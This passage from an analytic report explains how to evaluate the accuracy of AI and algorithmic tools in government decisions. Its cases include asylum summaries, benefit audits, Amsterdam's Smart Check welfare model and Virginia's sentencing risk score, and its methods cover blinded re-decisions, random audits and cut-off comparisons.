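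These methods treat each judgement as a noisy reading of a hidden true answer. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* that disagreement can also reflect real uncertainty. They studied comatose patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of the 2,497 patients, nobody could learn whether the patient would have recovered, because doctors had withdrawn life support or for some other reason. Three to five experts independently estimated each patient's chance of recovery on a scale of seven ranges. Shen and colleagues treat these estimates as evidence of what experts believe, not as the missing outcomes. Two experts who estimate 5 and 20 per cent may both be reasonable, and a yes-or-no question would have hidden the difference between them.

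### When both officials read the same summary

The calculation fails badly when officials make the same mistakes. Suppose two officials, each right 90 per cent of the time, start reading the same AI summaries instead of the full transcripts. In ten of every 100 claims, the summary leaves out something crucial and leads both to the wrong decision. On the other 90, they do as well as before.

| | Reading transcripts | Reading the same summaries |
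|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the officials | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy calculated from their agreement | 90% | 91% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 81% |

The officials agree slightly more, so their estimated accuracy goes up while their true accuracy falls by nine points. Adding a third official who reads the transcripts and is right 90 per cent of the time does not correct the estimate. This official agrees with each of the others on only 75 per cent of claims, so the calculation for three officials puts the summary readers' accuracy at 91 per cent and the transcript reader's at 80, when the true figures are 81 and 90. The ranking is reversed because the calculation counts the summary readers' shared mistakes as evidence that they are reliable.

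Officials can make the same mistakes without AI too. They attend the same training and use the same country policy notes, and a mistranslation in an interview will mislead everyone who reads the transcript. Researchers sometimes have to accept the risk that experts agree on a wrong answer. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose treating a decision as correct when the records suggest that nearly every expert would have made it. They tried this on 83,311 reports to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. If a model put the chance that staff would investigate a report below 5 per cent, they treated the staff's decision not to investigate as correct. They acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a misconception or bias. Officials who all use the same AI tool may also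 agree because it misled them in the same way.

Varying the tool at random can show whether officials take their view of a case from it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026) describes a field experiment of this kind in admissions at a selective American college. Two predictive models can disagree about the same applicant, so whether an admissions officer sees the more favourable score depends only on which model supplied it. If decisions follow the score, arbitrary choices made while building the model affect who gets in. An asylum office could similarly prepare two summaries of each transcript with different models and give each official one at random. If the choice of summary changes the decisions, at least some of them depend on the summary's wording or omissions. The test does not require knowing the right answers, though it would miss an omission that both summaries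 shared.

### Agreement with past decisions

Developers often measure a decision tool's accuracy by how well it reproduces past decisions. Research on American asylum courts shows that a high score on this test can mean little. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn (2017) predicted case outcomes with 80 per cent accuracy on the day each case opened, mainly from the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. A model like this has learned which judges are strict, and it can match four in five decisions with almost no information about what happened to the applicant.

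The comparison can also penalise a good tool. If past decisions were right 80 per cent of the time, a tool that was always right would match only 80 per cent of them, and one that copied the officials' usual mistakes would score higher.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the materials from an earlier experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy was legally irrelevant, but it influenced the judges. GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. Scoring GPT-4o by its agreement with the judges would therefore have penalized it for deciding better. One simulated appeal is a narrow test, though, and people who think judges should leave room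 for mercy would dispute what counts as a correct decision.

### Re-examining disability claims

Researchers have studied second decisions on American disability benefits for decades. In the 1960s the sociologist Saad Nagi arranged for teams that included doctors, psychologists and vocational specialists to examine about 2,500 applicants directly. *Disability and Rehabilitation* (1969) reports that the teams judged about 19 per cent of the people awarded benefits able to work, and about 48 per cent of those refused unable to work.

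Those figures are not a direct count of the agency's mistakes. The teams met the applicants, while the agency worked mainly from papers, so some of the disagreement came from evidence the agency never had. The teams could also be wrong, and a clinical view that somebody is unable to work may differ from the legal test. However, an examination in person is better evidence of whether the right people received benefits than another reading of the file.

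In *How Large Are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process?* (2004), Benítez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust used applicants' own reports as the second judgement. For people in a national survey who had applied for benefits between 1992 and 1996, they compared the agency's final decision, after any appeals, with the applicants' survey answers about their ability to work. They assumed that both were noisy but unbiased indicators of true disability. Under that assumption, they estimated that about 20 per cent of the people awarded benefits were not disabled and that about 60 per cent of those refused benefits were disabled.

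If the agency's decisions are unbiased, it awards benefits to as many people as are truly disabled, so its wrongful awards and wrongful refusals must be equal in number. The published rates fit this if the agency accepts about 750 of every 1,000 applicants and refuses 250, with 150 wrong decisions in each group. The error rate would then be higher among refusals only because there are fewer of them, not because the agency is too harsh. Overall, about 30 per cent of decisions would be wrong.

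The applicants' own reports are the weak point. People who were refused may exaggerate their condition to a survey interviewer to justify having applied, and those receiving benefits may be reluctant to say they could work. If both groups exaggerated to a similar degree, the agency's awards would look more accurate than they were and its refusals less accurate. Nagi's clinical teams had no such motive, and they too found that refusals were wrong more often than awards. The two studies therefore support the conclusion that many refusals were wrong, but they do not establish an exact rate.

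### Canadian judges who check each other

*Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) uses a court procedure that routinely produces second decisions. Refugee claimants refused by Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board could ask the Federal Court to review the refusal. One judge read the papers and decided whether there was an arguable case. If the judge found one, the case went to a hearing, usually before a different judge. The court assigned judges almost at random at both stages.

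Suppose judges A and B receive similar groups of claimants and each send 12 of every 100 to a hearing, where seven of A's succeed but only four of B's. A must have been better at picking the cases that other judges would find strong. Norris used this reasoning to build a statistical model that separates how strict each judge was from how consistently the judge distinguished strong cases from weak ones.

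On average, two first-stage judges who approved the same share of claimants would disagree on 13.2 per cent of all claimants. An equally strict colleague would reject 57.6 per cent of an average judge's approvals. These figures imply that each judge approved about 11 or 12 per cent of claimants. Two judges who approved that share at random would disagree on about 20 per cent of claimants, so the real judges agreed only moderately more often than they would have by chance. Norris also estimates that 19.4 per cent of refusals would have been overturned if every claimant had received a hearing, compared with the 6 per cent overturned in practice.

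Comparing the judges' approval rates would have shown none of this, since Fischman's minimum is zero for two equally strict judges. A 1974 American study by Partridge and Eldridge, summarised by Norris, provides similar evidence. Fifty federal judges proposed sentences for identical files, and the sentences varied widely, but mostly not because certain judges were always harsher.

Equally strict judges may disagree because they weigh things differently, with one caring more about procedural flaws, for example, and another about the substance of the claim. They may also disagree because one of them misses or misreads something they would have noticed on another day. If differences in outlook were important, certain pairs of judges would agree unusually often. Norris found no sign of such pairs, which points to judges missing or misreading things. Judges also became more consistent with experience,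 especially in their first year, and heavy workloads made those with less than five years' experience less consistent. If the same is true of the Home Office's asylum officials, few of whom stay long, a tool that points out evidence they have overlooked could help considerably.

Norris measured consistency, not accuracy. The model defines a strong case as one that judges on average would approve. The judges were also deciding whether the refusal had been reasonable, not whether the claimant was a refugee. The estimates assume that judges' mistakes at the two stages are unrelated, even though both judges rely on the same record. A survey offers some outside support, since refugee lawyers' opinions of individual judges matched the estimates fairly well.

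### Trials in which graders score the work

Researchers often test language models on legal work by having experts grade what people write with and without the models. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave 127 law students six legal tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. They randomly assigned students to do each task with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model or without AI. Graders scored the work without knowing which tool, if any, the student had used. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity in five of the six tasks. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some invented material, while those using Vincent AI invented about as much as those without AI.

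Blind grading prevents opinions about AI from affecting the marks, but the marks still measure the quality of the writing, which a tool can improve without making the decision more accurate. Students working on set tasks also differ from officials deciding real claims.

In the largest trial with real judges, Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann's *Courts of Tomorrow*, 1,559 trial judges in 118 Pakistani courts were randomised into three groups. Two groups had access to JudgeGPT, an assistant built for Pakistani courts. One of these was trained to use it, and the other received general training on technology and law. The third group received only the general training. Judges used the assistant mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. With suitable training, it raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3 per cent with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments, according to Telkom University's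 *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a reposted press report.

The evidence for the increase in cases is stronger than the evidence on quality. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, lists a random sample of 50 judgments from before the training and 50 from after it, along with course assignments graded by teaching assistants. If the sample is 100 judgments in total, the comparison could miss a fall of 20 percentage points in the share of satisfactory judgments. Unless the researchers compared the judgments by group, it would also mix the effect of AI with the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods.

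Some evaluations don't blind the graders. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test in which language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and the judges who marked the written papers knew that a machine had produced them. The judges maintained that this had not biased them because the papers were so much worse than human ones. They may be right, since the models cited the law wrongly and invented material, but graders can't observe their own bias. Mixing in unlabelled papers by human candidates would have been an easy way to check.

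### How to run a blinded re-decision

A trial that randomises which cases get the AI can use second decisions to measure the AI's effect on accuracy. The evaluator draws a random sample of cases from both groups, including granted cases, and has reviewers decide them again. Reviewers receive the file as it stood on the day of the first decision, including the interview transcript and, where possible, the recording. They should not receive the AI summary, since they would repeat its mistakes, or the decision letter, since its style could show that the official had used AI. The file should also exclude evidence that arrived later if the aim is to measure how well officials used what they had.

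Reviewers' mistakes shrink the measured difference between the two groups, as in the earlier calculation for the Home Office's Calibre scores. If those mistakes are unrelated to the officials' and reviewers are right with probability r, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 2r − 1. In the example of the misleading summaries, a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time agrees with officials on 82 per cent of claims without the tool and 75 per cent with it. Dividing the unrounded fall of 7.2 points by 0.8 gives the true fall in accuracy of nine points. The two officials agreed with each other slightly more often with the tool than without it.

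The evaluator therefore has to know how reliable the reviewers are. At least some files should go to two reviewers who do not confer, and a few should return to the same reviewer several months later. The first comparison measures all the disagreement between reviewers, and the second shows how much comes from one person judging the same file differently at different times. Reviewers tend to share training and assumptions, so their agreement will probably overstate r. Dividing by too large a number then makes the tool's effect, good or bad, look smaller than it is.

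Reviewers should give a probability as well as a decision, as the cardiac experts did. If two competent reviewers disagree, or both put the chance of a well-founded claim near the threshold for granting it, the case may have no clear answer. The evaluator can report results separately for cases where the reviewers agree. This keeps the comparison fair, because reviewers who don't know which group a file came from will mark cases as contested equally often in both groups, apart from chance. The evaluator should also count claims granted that reviewers would have refused separately from claims refused that they would have granted, because the loss ratio may weight the two mistakes differently.

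If officials and reviewers are both right about 90 per cent of the time, a five-point fall in officials' accuracy lowers agreement by four points, and detecting that with 80 per cent power takes roughly 1,500 reviewed cases in each group. If reviewers are right only 80 per cent of the time, agreement falls by three points and the number of cases needed rises to about 3,400. Paying for better reviewers can therefore cost less than reviewing more files. Only a subset of the files needs a second reviewer, mainly to measure reliability.

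Some reviewers should come from outside the agency. If its staff have all learned to distrust applicants who remember dates badly, an internal reviewer will repeat the official's mistake, and a tool that corrected it would reduce agreement with the reviewer. Retired tribunal judges or experienced refugee lawyers would bring different assumptions. If the tool looks helpful to internal reviewers and harmful to external ones, the two groups disagree about the standard, and reviewing more files will not resolve that.

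## Checking a random sample against the facts

A second official who reads the same file can repeat the first one's mistake. For many benefit decisions, the agency can do a better check by asking an outside source, such as an employer who knows what a claimant earned or a bank that has a record of her savings. Checking every claim this way would cost too much, but an agency can check a few hundred or a few thousand. If it picks those claims at random, the share of mistakes among them is a fair estimate of the share among all claims.

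### Why the sample must include people the system cleared

Most agencies already investigate some claims, but they choose the ones that look suspicious. Between 2017 and 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and referred the highest-scoring ones for investigation, about 1,000 a year on average, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023).

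Suppose that investigators find mistakes in 300 of 1,000 flagged files, or 30 per cent. The model has done better than picking files at random only if the rate is lower among the other 29,000 files, so investigators also have to check some of the people the model cleared. Say they check 500 at random and find mistakes in 25, or 5 per cent. The model is then good at picking files, since a flagged file is six times as likely to contain a mistake as a cleared one. But it still misses about 1,450 of the 1,750 files with mistakes. With a sample of 500, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 900 to 2,000.

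Investigators checked every flagged file but only one in 58 of the others, so each cleared file in the sample has to count 58 times. They found 300 mistakes among the flagged files and 25 among the sampled cleared files, which gives 300 + 25 × 58 = 1,750 mistakes among 30,000 people, or just under 6 per cent. Without this weighting, the rate would be 325 in 1,500, or 22 per cent.

Without the random check, the model's mistakes also reinforce themselves. The city records errors only in the files it investigates, which is the selective labels problem again. If it retrains the model on those files, the model learns mostly about the kinds of people it already flagged.

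Investigators must look equally hard at both groups, or differences in their effort will distort the comparison. *Reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, states that Rotterdam's staff always investigated people in the same way, whichever method had selected them. It would be safer still if investigators did not know which method had selected each person.

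### Auditing unemployment benefits, paid and refused

The United States has audited unemployment insurance in this way for decades, through its Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme. Each week, every state draws a random sample of the claims it has paid and another of the claims it has denied. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets the minimum at 480 paid claims a year (360 in the ten smallest states) and 450 denials. Investigators independent of the original decision then verify the claimant's wages, ask the employer why the job ended and, where it matters, contact others such as a doctor or trade union.

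The denials come in three equal groups. Monetary denials go to people who earned too little beforehand, separation denials to people who left their job for a reason that disqualifies them, and nonseparation denials to people who fail a continuing condition, such as being available for work. The U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, a filing that explains the programme's statistics, gives these results for the year to June 2023:

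| Type of denial | Denials audited | All denials | Wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 7,469 | 1.43 million | 11.3% |
| Separation | 7,719 | 1.41 million | 11.1% |
| Nonseparation | 7,726 | 3.30 million | 12.9% |

These rates imply about 740,000 wrong denials in a year, or 12 per cent of all denials. The agency or an appeal had corrected about one in six of them before the auditors finished. Some of the others may have been corrected later, but the figures confirm that appeals reveal only a small share of the mistakes. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke 2025), an issue brief for the National Employment Law Project, reports that between 9 and 19 per cent of denials were wrong in each of the past ten years.

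An audit of paid claims cannot find people who were wrongly denied all benefits. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*, 12.65 per cent of the money paid out in the year to June 2025 was overpaid and only 0.50 per cent was underpaid. The underpayment figure covers only people who received something, so the two figures alone make the system look more generous than it is.

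The national estimates are precise to within a percentage point, but those for a single state are much rougher. Arizona's auditors checked 151 separation denials and estimated that 13 per cent were wrong, with a margin of error of nearly six points.

### Food assistance and tax

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poorer American households buy food, has a similar system. State reviewers check a random sample of households, about 1,000 a year in a large state, and federal reviewers re-check some of their work. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion.

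That rate adds overpayments to underpayments, so a dollar wrongly given counts the same as a dollar wrongly withheld (a loss ratio of 1). It also leaves out households that were wrongly turned away, which reviewers check separately. An AI tool that made officials much stricter could therefore lower the rate while more eligible families were refused food benefits.

Under a 2025 law, states with error rates of 6 per cent or more will have to pay between 5 and 15 per cent of their benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. This gives them a reason both to make fewer mistakes and to report fewer. The agriculture department published no national rate for 2015 or 2016 because of problems with the quality of the states' data. If a state's error rate fell after it adopted an AI tool, an evaluator would want to know whether its reviewers had changed too.

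The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most of the tax returns it audits because they look suspicious. Its National Research Program also audits returns at random, at one time about 14,000 individual returns a year. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the formula that picks suspicious returns. It estimated that taxpayers voluntarily paid about 85 per cent of what they owed for 2022 on time, an estimate that rests largely on audits of earlier years' returns. Some auditors find far more unreported income than others on similar returns, so IRS statisticians raise the totals to allow for what the rest probably missed.

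### When an error is only missing paperwork

Auditors can find an error in a decision whose outcome was right. O'Rourke reports that 97 per cent of California's monetary denials in 2023 contained an error, but only 26 per cent were wrong denials. The state often failed to check whether claimants qualified on more recent earnings, which the law required it to do. In most of those cases the claimant would not have qualified anyway.

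An evaluation that reported the first figure would suggest that California almost never made a correct decision. If an AI tool made sure that officials did the missing check, the error rate could drop from 97 to perhaps 30 per cent while hardly any more people received benefits. That drop would reflect a real improvement in procedure, but it would be a poor guide to how many outcomes had changed.

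Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has the opposite problem. CMS (2026), the agency in charge, counts a payment as proper only if there is enough documentation to support it. KFF's *A Look at the Medicaid Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM) Program* reports that 77 per cent of improper payments in 2025 came from insufficient documentation. Some of the patients involved were probably eligible and some were not, and the audit cannot separate them. A tool that files documents neatly would reduce this kind of error even if it had no effect on who received care.

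### Comparing decisions made with and without AI

An agency with a standing audit has already paid for most of what it needs to evaluate an AI tool. If it assigns claims at random to officials with and without the tool, it can audit a random sample of both paid and refused claims from each group. Auditors should not know which group a claim came from. Unlike the Dane County bail trial, this would give the total number of mistakes of each kind, as well as how the tool changes that number.

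Random assignment matters because error rates change for many reasons besides the use of AI. The national overpayment rate for unemployment benefit rose from 8.7 per cent in the year to June 2020 to 21.1 per cent in the year to June 2022, then fell to 14.4 per cent a year later. A state that introduced an AI tool in July 2022 could have credited it with cutting overpayments by a third, when the whole country was recovering from the pandemic.

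The samples would need to be larger. Investigators found errors in about 16 per cent of paid claims in the year to June 2023. If one state split its 480 audits evenly between the two groups, it could reliably detect only a difference in error rates of about nine percentage points. Ten states running the same trial together could detect a difference of three points.

Auditing only the claims where the tool and the official disagree takes fewer audits. Suppose the tool processes 10,000 claims in the background while officials decide them without seeing its output, and the two reach the same answer on 9,000. On those claims they are either both right or both wrong, so the 9,000 add the same number of mistakes to each side and need no audit. Auditors check a random 300 of the remaining 1,000 and find that the official was right in 180 and the tool in 120. At that rate, the tool would have made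 about 600 mistakes on the 1,000 disputed claims and the officials about 400, so following the tool automatically would have added about two mistakes per 100 claims overall. The margin of error is about 1.1 points. Comparing two separate groups of claims with error rates around 10 per cent would take about 5,700 audits per group to reach the same margin.

This shortcut compares the AI working alone with humans working alone. It can't show what officials would do after reading the tool's output. To learn that, the agency still needs to give the tool to some officials and not to others. The shortcut also can't show how many mistakes the AI or the humans make in total, because nobody has checked the claims on which they agree.

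### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2023 Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check on live welfare applications. Caseworkers there check each application for irregularities and can refer it to the enforcement department, which may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to take over that first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

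Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and any previous benefits, and flagged it if the score was above 0.56. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story, reports that the developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. They avoided using gender, nationality and age.

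The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured bias by the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. By this measure, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship. Another measure showed bias against the Dutch. In one set of test results, 40 per cent of the Dutch people flagged had done nothing that warranted investigation, compared with 33 per cent of the non-Dutch. The developers changed how much weight past cases had in training, and the difference on the city's measure largely disappeared. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

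In the live pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers' process had, and its flags were about as likely to be justified. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were also more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

Staff judged whether each flag was correct. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's own entry in the Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee looked at each flagged application and decided whether it was worth investigating. Only then did a colleague investigate whether the person was entitled to welfare. A flag could therefore be "correct" for someone who turned out to be fully entitled, and the employee who judged it knew that the model had raised it. The city conceded that its labels were open to interpretation. Applications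 that the model cleared went to ordinary processing, where staff could still refer them. None of the published accounts describes a random check of those applications, so the number of mistakes the model missed is unknown.

The accounts also conflict on the comparison with caseworkers. According to MIT Technology Review, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's entry fits the second account better, since it mentions staff checking the model's flags but no parallel screening. If that account is right, the finding that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers depends on how caseworkers had done with earlier applications, which is weaker evidence than a simultaneous comparison.

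The evidence of bias may be weak too, and the ratio of error rates alone does not show whether it is. If there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 36 men and 44 women, women would be 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but chance could easily produce that difference. If it wrongly flagged 180 men and 220 women, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be an unlikely explanation.

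In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing, but acknowledged that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

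Stopping was defensible because the city had set two tests in advance and the model failed both. But applicants went back to a screening process that, according to the city's own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. If caseworkers had screened a random half of the applications during the pilot, and investigators had fully examined a random sample of all applicants, the city would have known which process was worse.

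### Test cases written with a known answer

An evaluator can avoid investigations by inventing cases with known right answers. In one, an applicant's second payslip might put her just over the income limit for a benefit, so the right decision is to refuse. Officials then decide the case with or without the tool. This costs little, harms nobody, and lets the evaluator change one detail at a time. If changing only the applicant's nationality changes the tool's advice, and nationality is irrelevant to the rule, the tool is wrong in at least one of the two cases. Invented cases can also test the auditors. An agency that slips 100 of them into the auditors' queue will learn how often they miss a mistake or see one that isn't there.

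Failing a case written for the test is strong evidence against a tool, but passing one is weaker evidence in its favour, because the writer includes the facts needed to decide it. Real files contain blurred scans, contradictory dates and irrelevant pages, and often the decisive document is missing. Suppose a tool is right on 98 per cent of tidy cases and 70 per cent of messy ones. If nine in ten test cases are tidy, it will score 95 per cent on the test. If half the real files are messy, it will be right on 84 per cent of them.

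The share of a model's flags that are right also depends on the proportion of problem cases. More than half of the past cases used to train Smart Check carried the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. If a model flags 80 per cent of the problem cases and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest, 80 per cent of its flags are right when half the cases are problems, but only 23 per cent are right when 7 per cent of the cases are problems. An evaluator can correct a test set for this if they know the real proportion, which requires a random sample of real files.

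Officials may also behave differently in a test. They read more carefully when they know somebody is marking them, but may stop reading when they use a tool every day. Mixing invented claims into their normal work would help, if the agency can make the claims look real and stop any payment before it goes out.

### What auditors miss, and whom they burden

How much error an audit finds depends on its methods. In 1991 the Department of Labor tried replacing face-to-face interviews in unemployment audits with telephone calls. This halved the cost, but in three of the four states the telephone audits found only 60 per cent as much overpayment as the interviews did. By 2023, investigators interviewed fewer than one in 100 claimants in person. They now have other sources, including a national database of new hires, but the official error rates may still understate the problem.

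Many claimants don't answer the auditors. In the year to June 2023, auditors had no contact with 19 per cent of people in the paid sample and between 43 and 57 per cent in the three samples of denials. They still completed nearly all the cases, using agency records and information from employers. Among paid claims, they found errors in 25 per cent of cases where the claimant had not replied and 14 per cent where the claimant had. Claimants who didn't reply may have had more to hide, but claimants have to supply information to remain eligible, so failing to reply can itself lead to a finding of error.

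The auditors of denials also check only the reason the agency gave. If it refused someone for being unavailable for work, they investigate only availability, so a "wrong" denial may concern a person who was ineligible on some other ground. These limits don't invalidate a comparison between two randomly assigned groups, provided they affect both equally. They could affect the groups differently if a tool made officials' notes more complete, because auditors working mainly from records would find more to check in one group than the other.

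Some decisions depend on facts that no auditor can check. In an asylum claim, investigators could check whether a document is genuine or whether a summary of the interview left out something the applicant said. They can't check what would happen to her if she were sent home next year. An audit limited to checkable facts is still worthwhile, but a tool could do well on it and still make forecasts of the danger to applicants less accurate.

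Audits also burden people who have usually done nothing wrong. Until 2007 Amsterdam's policy was to visit the home of every welfare applicant. In a 2022 letter opposing the Smart Check algorithm, the council representing the city's welfare recipients called it disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent. A random audit is impartial, and it can help people, since states correct wrong denials when the law permits. To reduce the harm, an agency can rely on records first, keep home visits out of the sample, and promise not to penalise honest mistakes, which would probably also get more truthful answers.

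### Lotteries and cut-offs

When the outcome can be observed only after a lenient decision, a perfect audit would require releasing defendants or granting claims at random, which is rarely acceptable. A judge who believes a man will attack his former partner cannot release him to collect data, and refusing asylum by lottery would send some refugees back to danger.

Borderline cases are different, because the official has little reason to prefer either decision. If the chance that a defendant would offend is p, releasing him has an expected loss of p, and detaining him has an expected loss of ℓ(1 − p). The two are equal when

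p = ℓ ÷ (1 + ℓ).

If detaining a harmless person is a quarter as bad as releasing a dangerous one, release and detention have equal expected loss at a 20 per cent risk. At a 22 per cent risk, the expected loss is 0.22 for release and 0.195 for detention, where releasing a dangerous person counts as 1. Deciding 100 such cases by coin flip instead of detaining everyone would therefore add an expected loss equivalent to 1.25 wrongful releases. The court would also learn how roughly 50 people behaved whom it would otherwise have detained.

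The calculation depends on the court's estimates of risk, which may be what it wants to test. If half the people it rates at a 22 per cent risk would offend, the lottery would lead to far more offences than calculated, so the court should start with a handful of cases and stop if the results are bad. Many judges would refuse to take part, and a defendant who lost the coin flip would have a reasonable complaint. The case for a lottery is stronger when an agency has fewer places than eligible applicants, because it must turn some away anyway.

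Fixed cut-offs can produce similar evidence without a lottery. If a court detains everyone who scores above a certain number, the people just below it are almost the same as those just above. If 30 per cent of those just below reoffend after release, about 30 per cent of those just above would probably have done so too. A court willing to accept a risk of 40 per cent has therefore set its cut-off too low. This method works only if nobody adjusts scores to move people across the cut-off, nothing else, such as the level of supervision, changes at that point, and plenty of people score close to it. It provides no evidence about people with the highest scores.

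## From a pilot to a system in daily use

A trial or audit shows how a tool performed while someone was studying it. Much of what the evaluators tested may change once the institution gives the tool to all its intended users. The Home Office gave all asylum officials its policy search tool by July 2025 and its summary tool in April 2026, after pilots in which no more than 60 officials at a time used either tool.

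### Who checks the output

In the pilot, specialists removed faulty summaries before officials saw them. In April 2026 an MP asked how the Home Office would keep such summaries from officials once everyone had the tool. Norris, the minister, did not mention screening. He said that routine quality checks cover whether officials considered every document, and that staff could report errors in the policy search tool to a dedicated inbox. The department was still setting out the equivalent arrangements for summaries on the day the summary tool went live.

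Specialists did check some summaries afterwards. The 22 per cent failure rate mentioned earlier comes from their first assessment of 203 summaries between April and July 2026. At a second stage they examined 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15 per cent of the original sample, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Nobody outside the department knows exactly what counted as a failure, so the figures may not be comparable with the 9 per cent that specialists removed in the pilot. This sampling is a form of quality assurance, so Open Rights Group goes too far in claiming that live summaries have none.

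The group also stresses that 203 is only about 0.3 per cent of the estimated 70,000 cases processed in those months. This matters less than it seems, because if specialists chose the summaries at random, 203 would give the failure rate to within five or six percentage points, whether the tool had produced 2,000 summaries or 70,000. The bigger problem is that sampling measures faults without preventing them. If 15 per cent of 70,000 summaries were faulty, officials received about 10,500 faulty summaries in four months, and the pilot provides no evidence on what happens when they do.

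An inbox can't fill this gap, because officials can report only the errors they notice. An official who relies on a summary that leaves out a threat from the police has no reason to write in. The applicant would probably spot the omission, but applicants cannot see or correct the summaries, and the Home Office does not tell them when it has used AI.

Checks can also lapse. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that specialists were still testing the policy search tool, and that the department logged every question officials asked it. By August, another minister had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to Electronic Immigration Network. An auditor could still use the logs to check old answers.

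### Judges who stopped using the score

Officials may rely on a tool more or less over time, and Virginia has one of the longest records of this. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison space, it set out to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Its sentencing commission developed a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences, tried it in six court circuits, and launched a revised version statewide in July 2002. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the front of the sentencing papers recommended an alternative punishment, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

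*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares defendants just above the cut-off with those just below, who differed in little except the recommendation. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer, so the score influenced judges.

They also compared people eligible for the score with people who were not, before and after its launch. Any change that affected all courts, such as a general shift towards harsher sentences, should appear in both groups and cancel out. Neither the chance of incarceration nor the average sentence changed for eligible offenders, because judges had become more lenient with low scorers and harsher with high scorers, and the two effects offset each other.

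If the score had helped judges identify the riskier people, reoffending should have fallen. In the main analysis, new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. Most other versions of the calculation showed no significant change. A few suggested a fall in new charges after five or seven years, but people in that subsample also seem to have received slightly longer sentences, which could explain the fall. In the 2024 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that the score brought no detectable gains in public safety.

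Part of the reason is that judges had other goals. They followed only 44 per cent of the recommendations for an alternative punishment. At the same score, they were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 than older ones. The score itself counted youth against defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only nine. The judges were probably being lenient rather than misjudging young people's risk, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. An evaluation based only on reoffending leaves out this goal.

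To see whether judges went on using the score, Stevenson and Doleac repeated the cut-off comparison for successive two-year periods. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first period, smaller in the next, and not clearly different from zero in most later ones. The share of low scorers who received an alternative punishment also fell gradually, from between 45 and 50 per cent in the early years to between 35 and 40 per cent in the later ones. Virginia raised the cut-off slightly in July 2004, which brought somewhat riskier people into the low-risk group. This may account for a little of the decline, but it can't explain much because it affected few defendants.

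The score may have stood out more when it was new and training sessions reminded judges of it, or judges may have tried it and found that it told them little. Either way, an evaluation of the first two years would have overestimated its later influence. Stevenson found something similar in an earlier study of Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed their practice at first, then gradually returned to their old habits.

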